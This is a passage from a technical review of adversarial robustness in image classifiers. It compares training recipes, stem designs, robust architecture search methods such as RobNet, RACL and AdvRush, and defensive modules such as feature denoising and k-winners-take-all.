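Debenedetti and colleagues removed most of the augmentation instead of introducing it gradually. Their main network was XCiT-S12, a hybrid with 26 million parameters. It computes attention weights between channels instead of between patches, and also contains some convolutions. They changed the standard transformer recipe one step at a time and measured the results on ImageNet:

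| Recipe | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer recipe | 71.68 | 28.70 |
| + perturbation budget rises over 10 epochs | 71.98 | 29.36 |
| + only cropping, flipping and color changes | 71.70 | 38.78 |
| + weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.05 | 72.34 | 41.78 |

The lighter augmentation accounts for 9.4 of the 13.1 points gained. Adversarial perturbations already make the images harder to classify and act as a form of regularization, so heavy augmentation may use up capacity the network needs to resist the attack.

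The choice of recipe reversed the order of XCiT-S12 and DeiT-S. With the standard recipe, DeiT-S reached 32.7% and XCiT-S12 scored four points lower. With the lighter recipe, DeiT-S rose to 37.9% and XCiT-S12 scored almost four points higher than that. ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, failed to train with the standard recipe but reached 44.4% with the lighter one. Of these three networks, DeiT-S would therefore rank first in a comparison that used only the standard recipe, and ConvNeXt-T in one that used only the lighter recipe.

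Debenedetti and colleagues disagree with both earlier groups about augmentation. For DeiT-S, their recipe beat Bai and colleagues' gradually increasing augmentation by 2.4 points. Weight decay probably explains part of this, because Bai and colleagues had tried light augmentation without increasing weight decay. Mo and colleagues found that Mixup and CutMix improved robustness and only RandAugment reduced it. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, however, Debenedetti and colleagues found that Mixup and CutMix together lowered robust accuracy by one point, and that all the heavy augmentations together lowered it by nearly four.

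The starting weights may account for much of the disagreement. Mo and colleagues began with pretrained networks, while Debenedetti and colleagues trained on ImageNet from scratch. Singh and colleagues later initialized ConvNeXt-T with weights from ordinary ImageNet training, then added heavy augmentation to its adversarial training. Its robust accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.5%, whereas heavy augmentation from random weights had failed. ViT-S gained only 0.1 points at first, but extending training from 50 to 300 epochs raised its robust accuracy from 39.2% to 44.0%. Heavy augmentation therefore seems useful if the network starts from good weights and trains for long enough, while light augmentation is safer for short training from scratch.

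### How strong the training attack is

The recipe also affected how well a cheap attack worked during training. To measure this, Debenedetti and colleagues compared the loss after k attack steps with the loss after 200 steps:

$$d_k=\frac{\ell_k-\ell_{200}}{\ell_{200}}$$

A value near zero means that k steps were almost as effective as 200. One-step attacks came closer to the strength of 200-step attacks against XCiT-S12 and ConvNeXt-T with the lighter recipe than against ResNet-50 with GELU. They were very weak against XCiT-S12 with the standard recipe. The more robust networks had therefore trained on stronger attacks. This may be one cause of their robustness, but the comparison shows only a correlation.

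The largest version, XCiT-L12, has 104 million parameters and needed more than one attack step during adversarial training. With one step, it scored slightly higher than the medium-sized XCiT-M12 under a 10-step PGD attack, but 1.4 points lower under the first attack in AutoAttack. Training with two steps raised its AutoAttack score from 43.8% to 47.6%.

Gradient masking probably does not explain the results for the smaller XCiT-S12. The two gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack failed on 2,345 of the 5,000 test images. FAB then fooled the network on one of these, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, fooled it on none.

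### Patch stems and convolutional stems

The first layers of a network, called the stem, turn pixels into the representation that the main blocks process. A patch stem does this in one step, using non-overlapping patches of 16 × 16 pixels in ViT and 4 × 4 in ConvNeXt. A convolutional stem reaches the same resolution through overlapping convolutions that each halve the height and width, so ViT needs four and ConvNeXt needs two. Replacing the patch stem with a convolutional stem adds only 0.7 million parameters to ViT-S and almost none to ConvNeXt-T.

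Singh and colleagues trained networks with both stems against a two-step attack with the usual limit of 4/255 on each pixel value. They also tested two kinds of attack that the networks had not seen in training. The Euclidean attack limits the length of the whole perturbation to 2, enough to change all 150,528 numbers in the image by about 1.3/255 each. The sparse attack limits the sum of all changes to 75, enough to turn 25 black pixels white. The table shows results after 300 epochs with pretraining and heavy augmentation:

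| Network | Stem | Clean accuracy (%) | Per-pixel attack (%) | Euclidean attack (%) | Sparse attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 69.0 | 44.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 70.2 | 45.9 | 49.2 | 27.9 |
| ViT-S | Patch | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
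| ViT-S | Convolutional | 72.5 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |

The convolutional stem helped ViT-S by four points and ConvNeXt-T by about one against the attack used in training. It helped much more against unseen attacks, by around 10 to 13 points in every case. Singh and colleagues do not know why. No pretrained versions of the networks with convolutional stems existed, so these networks had 100 extra epochs of ordinary training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the stem also helped when both versions started from random weights.

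For ConvNeXt-T, however, the benefit of the convolutional stem depended on the training recipe. With pretraining and light augmentation, the convolutional-stem and patch-stem versions both scored 42.4% under the Euclidean attack. Heavy augmentation raised the convolutional-stem version to 47.8% and lowered the patch-stem version to 38.1%. The ConvNeXt-T that Debenedetti and colleagues trained with light augmentation scored 45.3% under this attack, although it had a patch stem. Some of the large difference in the table therefore comes from heavy augmentation harming the patch-stem version.

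The table also allows a fairly direct test of attention, because isotropic ConvNeXt has the same layout as ViT, with equal blocks at a single resolution, but uses convolutions in place of attention. With patch stems, the two were almost equally robust to all three attacks. With convolutional stems, ViT-S led by about two points under the per-pixel attack. The standard ConvNeXt-T, which processes the image in stages of decreasing resolution, beat both by more than four points when all three had patch stems. The staged layout may therefore matter more than the choice between attention and convolution, though ConvNeXt-T also has about six million more parameters.

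At a larger size, the better network depended on the attack. ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, both with convolutional stems and 87 to 89 million parameters, were trained for 250 epochs with the same two-step attack. ConvNeXt-B scored 56.1% under the per-pixel attack, 1.5 points more than ViT-B, but ViT-B led by 7.2 points under the Euclidean attack and by 8.7 under the sparse one. Another group trained Swin-B for longer and with a three-step attack, and it scored 56.2% under the per-pixel attack. With 5,000 test images, each of these scores has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B are effectively tied.

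### Small images and the need for data

For a long time, transformers compared less well with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Mo and colleagues found that Swin-S trailed a wide ResNet-50 by 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 but led it by 11.8 on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Swin-S also had fewer parameters. But it had been pretrained on ImageNet, so its lead on Imagenette may not be due to the architecture alone.

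Pretraining and extra data both help on CIFAR-10. Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 from scratch for 300 epochs and reached 39.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Synthetic images raised this to 47.9%, and adversarial pretraining on ImageNet raised it to 56.1%. A WRN-28-10 also pretrained on ImageNet, at low resolution, scored 54.9%.

With enough synthetic images, a plain transformer can do without pretraining. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained ViTs on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and 50 million generated images, and describe no pretraining. They used patches of 2 × 2 pixels, which give 256 patches per image. The table compares their results with those of wide residual networks at the usual budget of 8/255:

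| Network | Parameters (millions) | Generated images (millions) | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 50 | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Modified WRN-70-16 | 267 | 50 | 2,000 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 50 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 50 | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 50 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 | 300 | 10,000 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

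The best transformer, ViT-L/2, beat Peng and colleagues' modified WRN-70-16 by 3.9 points, but it trained for five times as many epochs. With equal training, its lead was 1.1 points. Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 is a fairer comparison because it also trained for 10,000 epochs. ViT-L/2 beat it by 1.3 points with fewer parameters and fewer distinct images.

Here too, networks with the same number of parameters can need different amounts of computation. A transformer applies nearly all its weights to every token, so ViT-B/2 needs about 85 million × 257 operations per image, or 22 billion. The same calculation gives about 78 billion for ViT-L/2, twice the 39 billion of WRN-70-16. ViT-B/2 is about as robust as WRN-70-16 and uses a little over half the computation. On CIFAR-100 these two networks were also nearly equal, at 42.74% and 42.67%.

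Generated images raised ViT-B/2's accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack from 56.9%, when it trained only on the original images, to 73.8%, when nine tenths of its training images were synthetic. Wu, Song and colleagues blame overfitting for the failure of earlier transformers, while Mo and colleagues observed underfitting. Both can be right, because Mo and colleagues trained for only 40 epochs. A transformer that starts from random weights learns slowly at first, and with only 50,000 images it may start to overfit before it becomes very robust.

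The optimizer also mattered. ViT-B/2 reached 75.1% clean accuracy with SGD and 94.4% with Lion, a newer optimizer. Switching a WRN-28-10 from SGD to Lion changed its robust accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the optimizer alone does not explain the transformer's success.

*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two new ways of generating training attacks with established methods on CIFAR-10. ViT-B/16 did considerably worse than the convolutional networks with every method. With two of the established methods, it scored 52.4% and 48.5% under AutoAttack, while DenseNet-121 scored 61.0% and 62.7%. These scores are not comparable with those in the table above, because the attack limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.5.

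Wei and colleagues trained all their networks for 100 epochs with the same learning rate and batch size. They attribute the transformer's poor results partly to training from scratch on a small dataset. The patch size may also have contributed. Unless they enlarged the images first, 16 × 16 pixel patches divide a CIFAR-10 image into only four patches, which leaves very little for attention to compare.

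Their other explanation is that attention produces noisy gradients, which make the training attack less accurate. The average size of the input gradient did vary more between batches for ViT-B/16 (a relative variation of 0.35) than for the convolutional networks ResNet-18 (0.25) and DenseNet-121 (0.27). But Debenedetti and colleagues had found that one-step attacks worked better against a well-trained XCiT than against ResNet-50. Noisy gradients may therefore result from poor training as much as from attention.

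## Automated search for robust architectures

In nearly all the experiments so far, people chose which designs to compare. Neural architecture search leaves that choice to a program, which searches thousands or even billions of combinations for a network that scores well. *HERCULES*, a survey of the field by Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2026), divides such methods into three parts. The search space defines which networks the program may build, the search strategy determines which of them it tries, and the performance estimate is used to judge each candidate without fully training it.

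### Cells, strategies and the cost of an estimate

Most searches for robust networks look for a cell, a small group of layers that is stacked many times to form the network. In NAS-Bench-201, a widely used search space, a cell has four nodes and six connections between them. Each connection carries one of five operations: a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution, average pooling, a shortcut, or nothing. This allows 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, but some are equivalent, which leaves 6,466 different ones. One is essentially the basic residual block.

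The simplest strategy is to try cells at random. Local search starts from one cell and repeatedly moves to a better cell that differs in a single operation. Evolutionary search makes altered copies of good networks. Gradient-based search replaces the choice between operations with continuous numbers that gradient descent can adjust.

Adversarial training increases the compute needed to estimate a candidate's quality. For each batch, a 7-step attack needs seven forward and backward passes through the network, and the weight update needs one more, so training takes about eight times as much compute as usual. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, trained all 6,466 NAS-Bench-201 networks this way on three datasets, with three runs each. The networks are small and were trained for only 50 epochs, but this still took about 107,000 GPU hours, or twelve years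 on a single GPU.

### RobNet and the shared network

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, reduced this computation with a supernet, a large network that contains every candidate as a part. The candidates share its weights, so none of them has to start training from scratch. Each connection in a RobNet cell can have a 3 × 3 separable convolution (which needs less computation than a standard convolution because it filters each channel separately before mixing them), a shortcut, both or neither. For each batch, the program switches off a random set of operations, uses seven steps of PGD to attack the remaining network, and updates that network's weights.

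Shared weights are a compromise between many candidates and suit none of them perfectly, so Guo and colleagues drew 1,000 candidates from the supernet and fine-tuned each one adversarially for three epochs before measuring its robust accuracy. They then fitted a linear classifier to distinguish the best 300 from the worst 300, given only which operations each network contained. It reached 98.7% accuracy on the data used to fit it. Nearly all its weights were positive, so adding almost any operation made the classifier more likely to place a network in the top group.

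Guo and colleagues concluded that dense connections improve robustness. But part of the effect may come from the larger network, because the additional operations often include convolutions, which add parameters. When they compared cells with similar numbers of convolutions, small and medium-sized cells were more robust with the convolutions between neighboring nodes than on connections that skip over nodes.

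The search space is vastly larger when every cell in the network can be different. To discard weak candidates early, Guo and colleagues measured how much an attack changes the relation between a cell's input and output. They multiplied each input channel by each output channel, averaged the products over all positions, and compared the resulting matrices for clean and attacked images. In a sample of 50 networks, those with larger differences in the deeper cells tended to have a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy.

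The network they selected this way, RobNet-free, has 5.5 million parameters. It had 52.6% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 46.9% for a WRN-28-10 with 36.5 million parameters.

### RACL and the Lipschitz constant

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, based their search method, RACL, on a bound that multiplies the sensitivity of successive parts of the network. During the search, every connection computes a weighted mixture of all the operations. With α for the weight of an operation and β for the weight of a connection, the Lipschitz constant of the loss satisfies

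$$\lambda \;\le\; C\prod_{\text{cells}}\;\prod_{\text{nodes } j}\;\sum_{i<j}\beta^{(i,j)}\sum_{o}\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\lambda_o$$

where C covers the final classifier and the loss function. λₒ is the Lipschitz constant of operation o, which is 0 for no connection, 1 for a shortcut, and the largest singular value of the weight matrix for a convolution.

RACL draws α and β from log-normal distributions and learns the mean and spread of each. Products of independent log-normal variables are also log-normal, and their sums are approximately log-normal, so RACL can estimate the distribution of the whole bound. The search then minimizes the classification loss while keeping the bound below a target with at least 90% probability.

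After adversarial training, the network found by RACL scored 49.3% under PGD-20. A network of the same size found by PC-DARTS, a search method that ignores robustness, scored 41.9%. RACL's network scored only 0.2 points higher than a RobNet with 5.7 million parameters. The RobNet figures are identical to those of Guo and colleagues, so Dong and colleagues probably copied them instead of retraining the networks. RACL was also sensitive to how its constraint was set, with four variants giving networks with between 45.5% and 53.3% accuracy under a 10-step attack.

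The bound fits poorly with RobNet's results. Adding a convolution or shortcut raises the bound, yet the denser RobNet cells were more robust. Extra depth can likewise improve robustness even as the bound rises.

### AdvRush and the curvature of the loss

Mok, Na and colleagues (2021), in *AdvRush*, avoided adversarial training during the search altogether. They started from an approximation of the loss near an image x:

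$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx \ell(x)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss surface curves. If H has a large positive eigenvalue, a small perturbation in the corresponding direction can raise the loss quickly. AdvRush therefore searches for an architecture whose loss has little curvature after ordinary training.

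It builds on DARTS, a gradient-based search method in which each connection computes

$$\bar o(x)=\sum_{o}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\;o(x)$$

If three operations have scores α of 2, 1 and 0, their shares of the mixture are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. When the search ends, the program keeps the operation with the highest score. The complete objective for the scores α and the network's weights ω is

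$$\min_\alpha\;\ell_{\text{val}}\big(\omega^*(\alpha),\alpha\big)+\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_x\ell_{\text{val}}(x+hz)-\nabla_x\ell_{\text{val}}(x)\big\|$$

$$\text{where}\quad \omega^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_\omega\,\ell_{\text{train}}(\omega,\alpha),\qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell)}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell)\|}$$

The program fits ω on one half of the CIFAR-10 training images and α on the other half. The penalty, weighted by γ, compares the loss gradient at an image with the gradient at a point a distance h away in the direction of a one-step attack. Where the loss is linear, the two gradients are equal and the penalty is zero. Comparing gradients takes much less computation than computing H, which has more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. Mok and colleagues set h to 1.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this changes each pixel value by about 7/255, close to the usual perturbation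 budget. The search runs for 50 epochs without the penalty and then 10 with it, because the loss surface of an untrained network is a poor guide to the architecture.

The theoretical case for this curvature penalty has two gaps. A steep but linear loss incurs no penalty, although an attacker can exploit it easily. The theorem that Mok and colleagues cite compares different weights within one architecture, so it doesn't show that curvature ranks different architectures correctly. Even so, after identical adversarial training, the AdvRush network scored 50.0% under AutoAttack, three percentage points more than RobNet-free.

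### Evolving networks with ordinary training

Evolutionary methods can change a network more freely because they don't need a supernet or gradients for the architecture. To save computation, some test candidates on adversarial images made in advance with another network. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) consider this test too weak, so *NERO-Net* attacks every candidate directly.

In each generation, NERO-Net makes four altered copies of the current best network, adding, removing or repeating layers and connections. Each copy gets 10 to 30 minutes of ordinary training. The program then scores it with

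$$F=\frac{17\,C\,A}{C+16A}$$

where C is clean accuracy and A is the share of correctly classified images that withstand a one-step attack with a budget of 8/255. A stronger attack would reduce almost every candidate to zero and leave the program no basis for selection. The formula favors clean accuracy. The best network scored 87.5% on C and 33.3% on A, and at that point a small gain in C raises F more than twice as much as an equal gain in A.

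Valentim and colleagues started their search from NSGA-Net, a network found by an earlier evolutionary search. After longer ordinary training, the evolved network withstood the one-step attack on 47.9% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 39.7% for NSGA-Net. However, both networks scored almost zero under PGD-20.

Adversarial training then reversed their order. The evolved network classified 34.0% of all test images correctly under AutoAttack, and NSGA-Net about 40%, although the evolved network has 26.7 million parameters and NSGA-Net has 3.4 million. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the larger network needed more training and a different recipe, which is plausible but untested. The evolved network did better against perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. It withstood them on 71% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 61% for NSGA-Net.

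### Measuring a whole search space

In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked every NAS-Bench-201 network after ordinary training. To separate the effect of a cell's layout from that of its size, they examined the 408 cells with exactly two 3 × 3 convolutions and no 1 × 1 convolutions, which all have the same number of parameters. Average accuracy under attack ranged from 21% to 40% across these cells, and most of the 20 best had the two convolutions one after the other. These averages include perturbations as small as 0.1/255, so they are not comparable with the usual robust accuracies.

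In the adversarially trained version of the benchmark, accuracy under a one-step attack on CIFAR-10 ranged from about 40% to 70%. The perturbation budget was probably 3/255, because the most robust network scored 69.8% at that budget and 53.7% at 8/255. The networks also differ in size, so capacity explains part of the range. Testing every cell led back to a design much like a residual block. The ten best cells usually used 3 × 3 convolutions for every connection except the one from input to output, where a shortcut worked best.

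Wu, Liu and colleagues also compared their results with those of Jung and colleagues to see which measurements predict robustness. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy under PGD after adversarial training, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. All attacks have a budget of 8/255.

| Measurement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 0.985 |
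| Clean accuracy after ordinary training | 0.970 |
| One-step attack after ordinary training | 0.937 |
| PGD after ordinary training | 0.382 |

PGD accuracy after ordinary training was the worst predictor, probably because the attack defeats nearly all such networks, so their scores barely differ. Clean accuracy after ordinary training was a better predictor than accuracy under either attack. This is a problem for methods such as NERO-Net, which look for robustness in ordinarily trained networks. But the high correlations are partly due to cells that perform badly on every measure. Among the best networks, the clean and robust rankings agree less closely.

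Clean accuracy also guided searches of this space almost as well as robust accuracy did. Wu, Liu and colleagues ran each strategy 100 times, with 150 evaluations per run, and measured the selected networks' accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Local search averaged 48.1% when guided by PGD accuracy and 47.8% when guided by clean accuracy, compared with about 47% for random search. The most robust network overall scored 48.2%.

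Proxy scores take even less computation because they require no attack and sometimes no training. Jung and colleagues tested two: the size of the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, and the largest eigenvalue of H, which is closely related to the AdvRush penalty. Both predicted the ranking well for one-step attacks and very small budgets, but not for larger budgets, especially under AutoAttack's adaptive version of PGD. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023) uses the same dataset, so it also concerns ordinary training.

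Weak attacks can mislead a search in a similar way. Jung and colleagues used local search to find networks that withstand a one-step attack with a perturbation budget of 1/255. These networks averaged 69.1% under that attack, close to the search space's best score of 69.2%. Under adaptive PGD with the same budget, they averaged only 23.2%, while the best score in the space was 54.0%.

One theoretical reason a proxy computed on clean images may fail is that it lacks information from attacked images. Wu, Liu and colleagues analyzed very wide networks using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one image changes the output for another. For adversarial training, their upper bound on test error under attack depends on a kernel computed from attacked images and from images attacked twice.

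### Searched and hand-designed networks at equal cost

The teams behind RobNet, RACL and AdvRush each reported that their own network beat the alternatives, but they used different training recipes. Huang, Lu and colleagues compared the three with hand-designed networks at about 5 billion operations per image. They enlarged the RACL and AdvRush networks by adding cells and channels, and trained everything with the same TRADES recipe. The results are averages over three runs:

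| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 (%) | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 84.62 | 51.66 | 25.26 |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.3 | 84.57 | 47.48 | 23.69 |
| RACL | 32.5 | 83.91 | 51.37 | 25.65 |
| AdvRush | 32.6 | 84.95 | 52.90 | 25.27 |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 | 85.46 | 54.42 | 26.75 |

Only AdvRush clearly beat the standard WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, by 1.2 points, and it had no lead on CIFAR-100. RACL was about level with WRN-28-10, and RobNet-large-v2 was four points worse. The hand-designed RobustResNet-A1 beat all three searched networks on both datasets with about 40% fewer parameters.

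RobNet's poor result contradicts the original experiments, in which RobNet-large-v2 reached 50.5% accuracy under PGD-20 and WRN-28-10 reached 47.1%. With the TRADES recipe, RobNet improved only to 52.8%, while WRN-28-10 rose to 55.9%. Much of RobNet's original lead may have come from poor training of WRN-28-10, because Huang, Lu and colleagues reached 52.4% with that network even with plain PGD training.

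The study behind RobustResNets compared so many networks that it was itself a kind of search, so comparing its results with those of automated methods doesn't simply pit people against programs. It measured candidates after full adversarial training, while RobNet, RACL and AdvRush relied on estimates that took less computation. It also varied how depth and width were divided among the stages. RACL and AdvRush search for cells and leave the overall layout fixed, so they can't discover the advantage of a small last stage. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024), a later search method, includes RobustResNets among its baselines.

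The test arguably favored large networks. RACL's original network had 3.6 million parameters, and the version in the table is nine times as large. A cell that works well in a small network may not be the best one to stack and widen. The test also left out RobNet-free, which had a sixth as many parameters as RobNet-large-v2 but outscored it by 2.3 points in the original experiments. No network in the comparison was close to the size for which RACL had chosen its cells, so the results don't show which approach is better for small networks.

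Search may also be more useful when a network has to run on a particular device. A phone or a microcontroller limits memory, energy use and response time, and two networks with equal numbers of operations can differ in all three. Gambella and colleagues describe methods that record how long each type of layer takes to run on the target chip, then add up these times to estimate a candidate network's speed. Designing and adversarially training a separate network for every device would take a lot of time and computation, so Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025), in *ProARD*, train one shared network from which a search can extract robust networks of many sizes.

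## Modules built in as defenses

Some researchers add a component mainly to resist attacks, such as a filter that cleans up a network's features. The component may make the network more robust, or it may only make the gradient less useful to the attacker. Either effect raises accuracy under a standard attack, so the important figure is how much of the gain over the same network without the component remains under an attack designed for it.

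### Feature denoising

A perturbation that is hard to see in an image can cause strong activations in the middle of a network, often in regions that show nothing relevant. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, treated these activations as noise and added blocks that average them away. Their best block replaces the features xᵢ at each position i with a weighted average over all positions:

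$$y_i=\frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_j f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j$$

The weight f depends on how well the features at the two positions match, and C(x) is the sum of the weights. This averaging is close to self-attention in a vision transformer, except that it averages the features themselves instead of a learned transformation of them. A 1 × 1 convolution processes the average, and a shortcut adds the result to the block's input.

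Averaging 100 positions would shrink independent noise tenfold. But an attacker who knows about the block can choose a perturbation that survives the averaging, so the network still needs adversarial training. Xie, Wu and colleagues put four blocks in a 152-layer residual network, one at the end of each stage, and trained it on ImageNet against a 30-step attack with a budget of 16/255. The PGD attacks in the table computed their gradients through the blocks:

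| Test | Without blocks (%) | With blocks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.5 | 55.7 |
| PGD, 2,000 steps | 39.2 | 42.6 |
| Five attacks without access to the network | 43.1 | 46.4 |

The last row uses five attacks from a 2017 competition, with a budget of 32/255, and counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all of them. The gain is about three points in every row. If the blocks had only hidden the gradient, the gain should have shrunk under longer attacks or under attacks that never used this network's gradient.

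Because the blocks also add parameters, Xie, Wu and colleagues tested a control that kept the 1 × 1 convolution and the shortcut but removed the averaging. Under PGD, this version did worse than every version with averaging, including simple 3 × 3 mean and median filters. Under the five competition attacks, it reached 44.1%, so the extra layers account for about one point of the 3.3-point gain. The simple filters did no better than the control against these attacks. After ordinary training, the blocks had no clear effect on clean accuracy.

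A larger network with denoising blocks won the 2018 competition, with 50.6% accuracy against 48 attacks from other teams, ten points ahead of the runner-up. It also had a different base network, so its lead doesn't show how much the blocks helped.

This gain held under stronger attacks, but there may be easier ways to get it. Xie and Yuille switched to stored normalization statistics late in training and gained 3.0 points over what seems to be the same baseline, without adding any component. It is unclear whether combining the two changes would give the sum of their gains. The PGD tests also targeted one random wrong class per image and predate AutoAttack, the usual measure, so the three points may not carry over to it.

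### Adjusting channels for each image

Batch normalization applies the same learned scale and shift to every image. Xu, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training*, added a module that computes them separately for each image:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x_c)=\nu_c(z)\,x_c+\mu_c(z)$$

Here x_c is channel c, and z is the output of the residual block's first convolution. A small convolutional network turns z into a scale ν and a shift μ for every channel. The module resembles squeeze-and-excitation with a shift added. It sits between the two convolutions in the first block of each stage and adds about 3% to the parameter count of a WRN-28-4.

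Xu and colleagues used a fast form of adversarial training that updates the perturbation and the weights in the same pass. They also improved the training recipe, which had a much larger effect than the module on CIFAR-10:

| Change to WRN-28-4 | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 81.04 | 40.56 |
| + larger attack steps in training | 77.75 | 45.10 |
| + ordinarily trained starting weights | 80.60 | 46.88 |
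| + conditional normalization | 80.99 | 48.09 |

The module contributed 1.2 of the 7.5 points. It had added 2.6 points with the original recipe, so comparing it with a poorly trained baseline would have doubled its apparent value. It added 1.2 points with TRADES, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on the larger WRN-34-10. These gains are small but all positive. Xu and colleagues tested only with PGD. Increasing the attack from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, but a gradient-free attack would be a better check for gradient masking.

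Channel-wise activation suppression, a 2021 method, rescales channels using a small extra classifier that predicts the label from the channels' average activations. The module multiplies each channel by the classifier's weight for that channel and the label, using the true label in training and the predicted label at test time. Feature separation and recalibration, from 2023, uses a learned mask to split activations into robust and non-robust parts. A small subnetwork then adjusts the non-robust part so that the network can still use the information in it.

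Both methods train the module adversarially along with the network. The suppression factors change abruptly when the guessed label changes, so a proper attack on that module has to target both the extra classifier and the final one. Neither method appears in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, which could independently confirm its gains.

### How k-winners-take-all hid its gradients

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to make the gradient useless to attackers by replacing every ReLU with the k-winners-take-all function, which zeroes all but the k largest values in a layer. A fixed sparsity ratio γ determines k. With γ = 0.1, a layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 positions keeps 6,553 of its 65,536 values.

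If a layer has the four values 3, 2.01, 2.00 and −1, and k = 2, the function keeps 3 and 2.01. A unit in the next layer with weights of 0, 1, −1 and 0 then outputs 2.01. If a perturbation raises the third value by 0.02, that value displaces the second, and the output jumps to −2.02. With ReLU, the output would only move from 0.01 to −0.01. Before the jump, the gradient with respect to the third value is exactly zero, so the attacker can't tell from it that raising this value would flip the output's sign.

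Xiao and colleagues proved that in wide layers with random weights, even small changes to the input almost always alter which values the layer keeps, so its output jumps. Training still works because changes to the weights cause far fewer of these jumps. They also argued that an attacker could not use a smooth approximation of the function, because its errors would build up from layer to layer.

In their tests on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, an 18-layer network had 13.1% robust accuracy after ordinary training and 50.0% after adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found several weaknesses in these tests. The gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps. The only attack that didn't use the network's own gradients came from a separately trained copy. Such attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. *Beware the Black-Box*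 (2020) adds that the original tests left out attackers who have the training data and can also query the network.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to succeed by chance. They then plotted the network's output scores along a random direction from a clean image. The scores stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again within a change of 0.1% of the input. The gradient was correct on each plateau, but it was no use for predicting the scores beyond that plateau.

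The remedy is to follow the slope of the loss averaged over a whole neighborhood. For Gaussian perturbations δ with standard deviation σ, this slope is

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\ell(x+\delta)\big]=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\big(\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x-\delta)\big)\,\delta\Big]$$

The right-hand side uses only values of the loss, so it takes the jumps into account. Averaging also makes the result smooth, even where ℓ is not. At each of 100 steps, Tramèr and colleagues estimated an average local gradient from 20,000 random perturbations with σ = 8/255, for a total of about two million evaluations per image. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

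The second result shows that k-winners-take-all ruined adversarial training, since 18-layer ReLU networks usually keep around half their accuracy under AutoAttack. This is probably because the training attack depended on the same useless gradients, so it produced weak adversarial images and the network learned to resist only those.

AutoAttack does not fully expose the problem. RobustBench lists a DenseNet-121 with this activation at 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but one more run of a gradient attack and 30 restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack reduced that to 7.40%.

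### Adding a module to a robust network

MeanSparse starts from a network that has already had adversarial training and adds an operation alongside its activation functions. For a channel with mean μ and a threshold T, the operation is

$$\mathrm{MS}(x)=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |x-\mu|\le T\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

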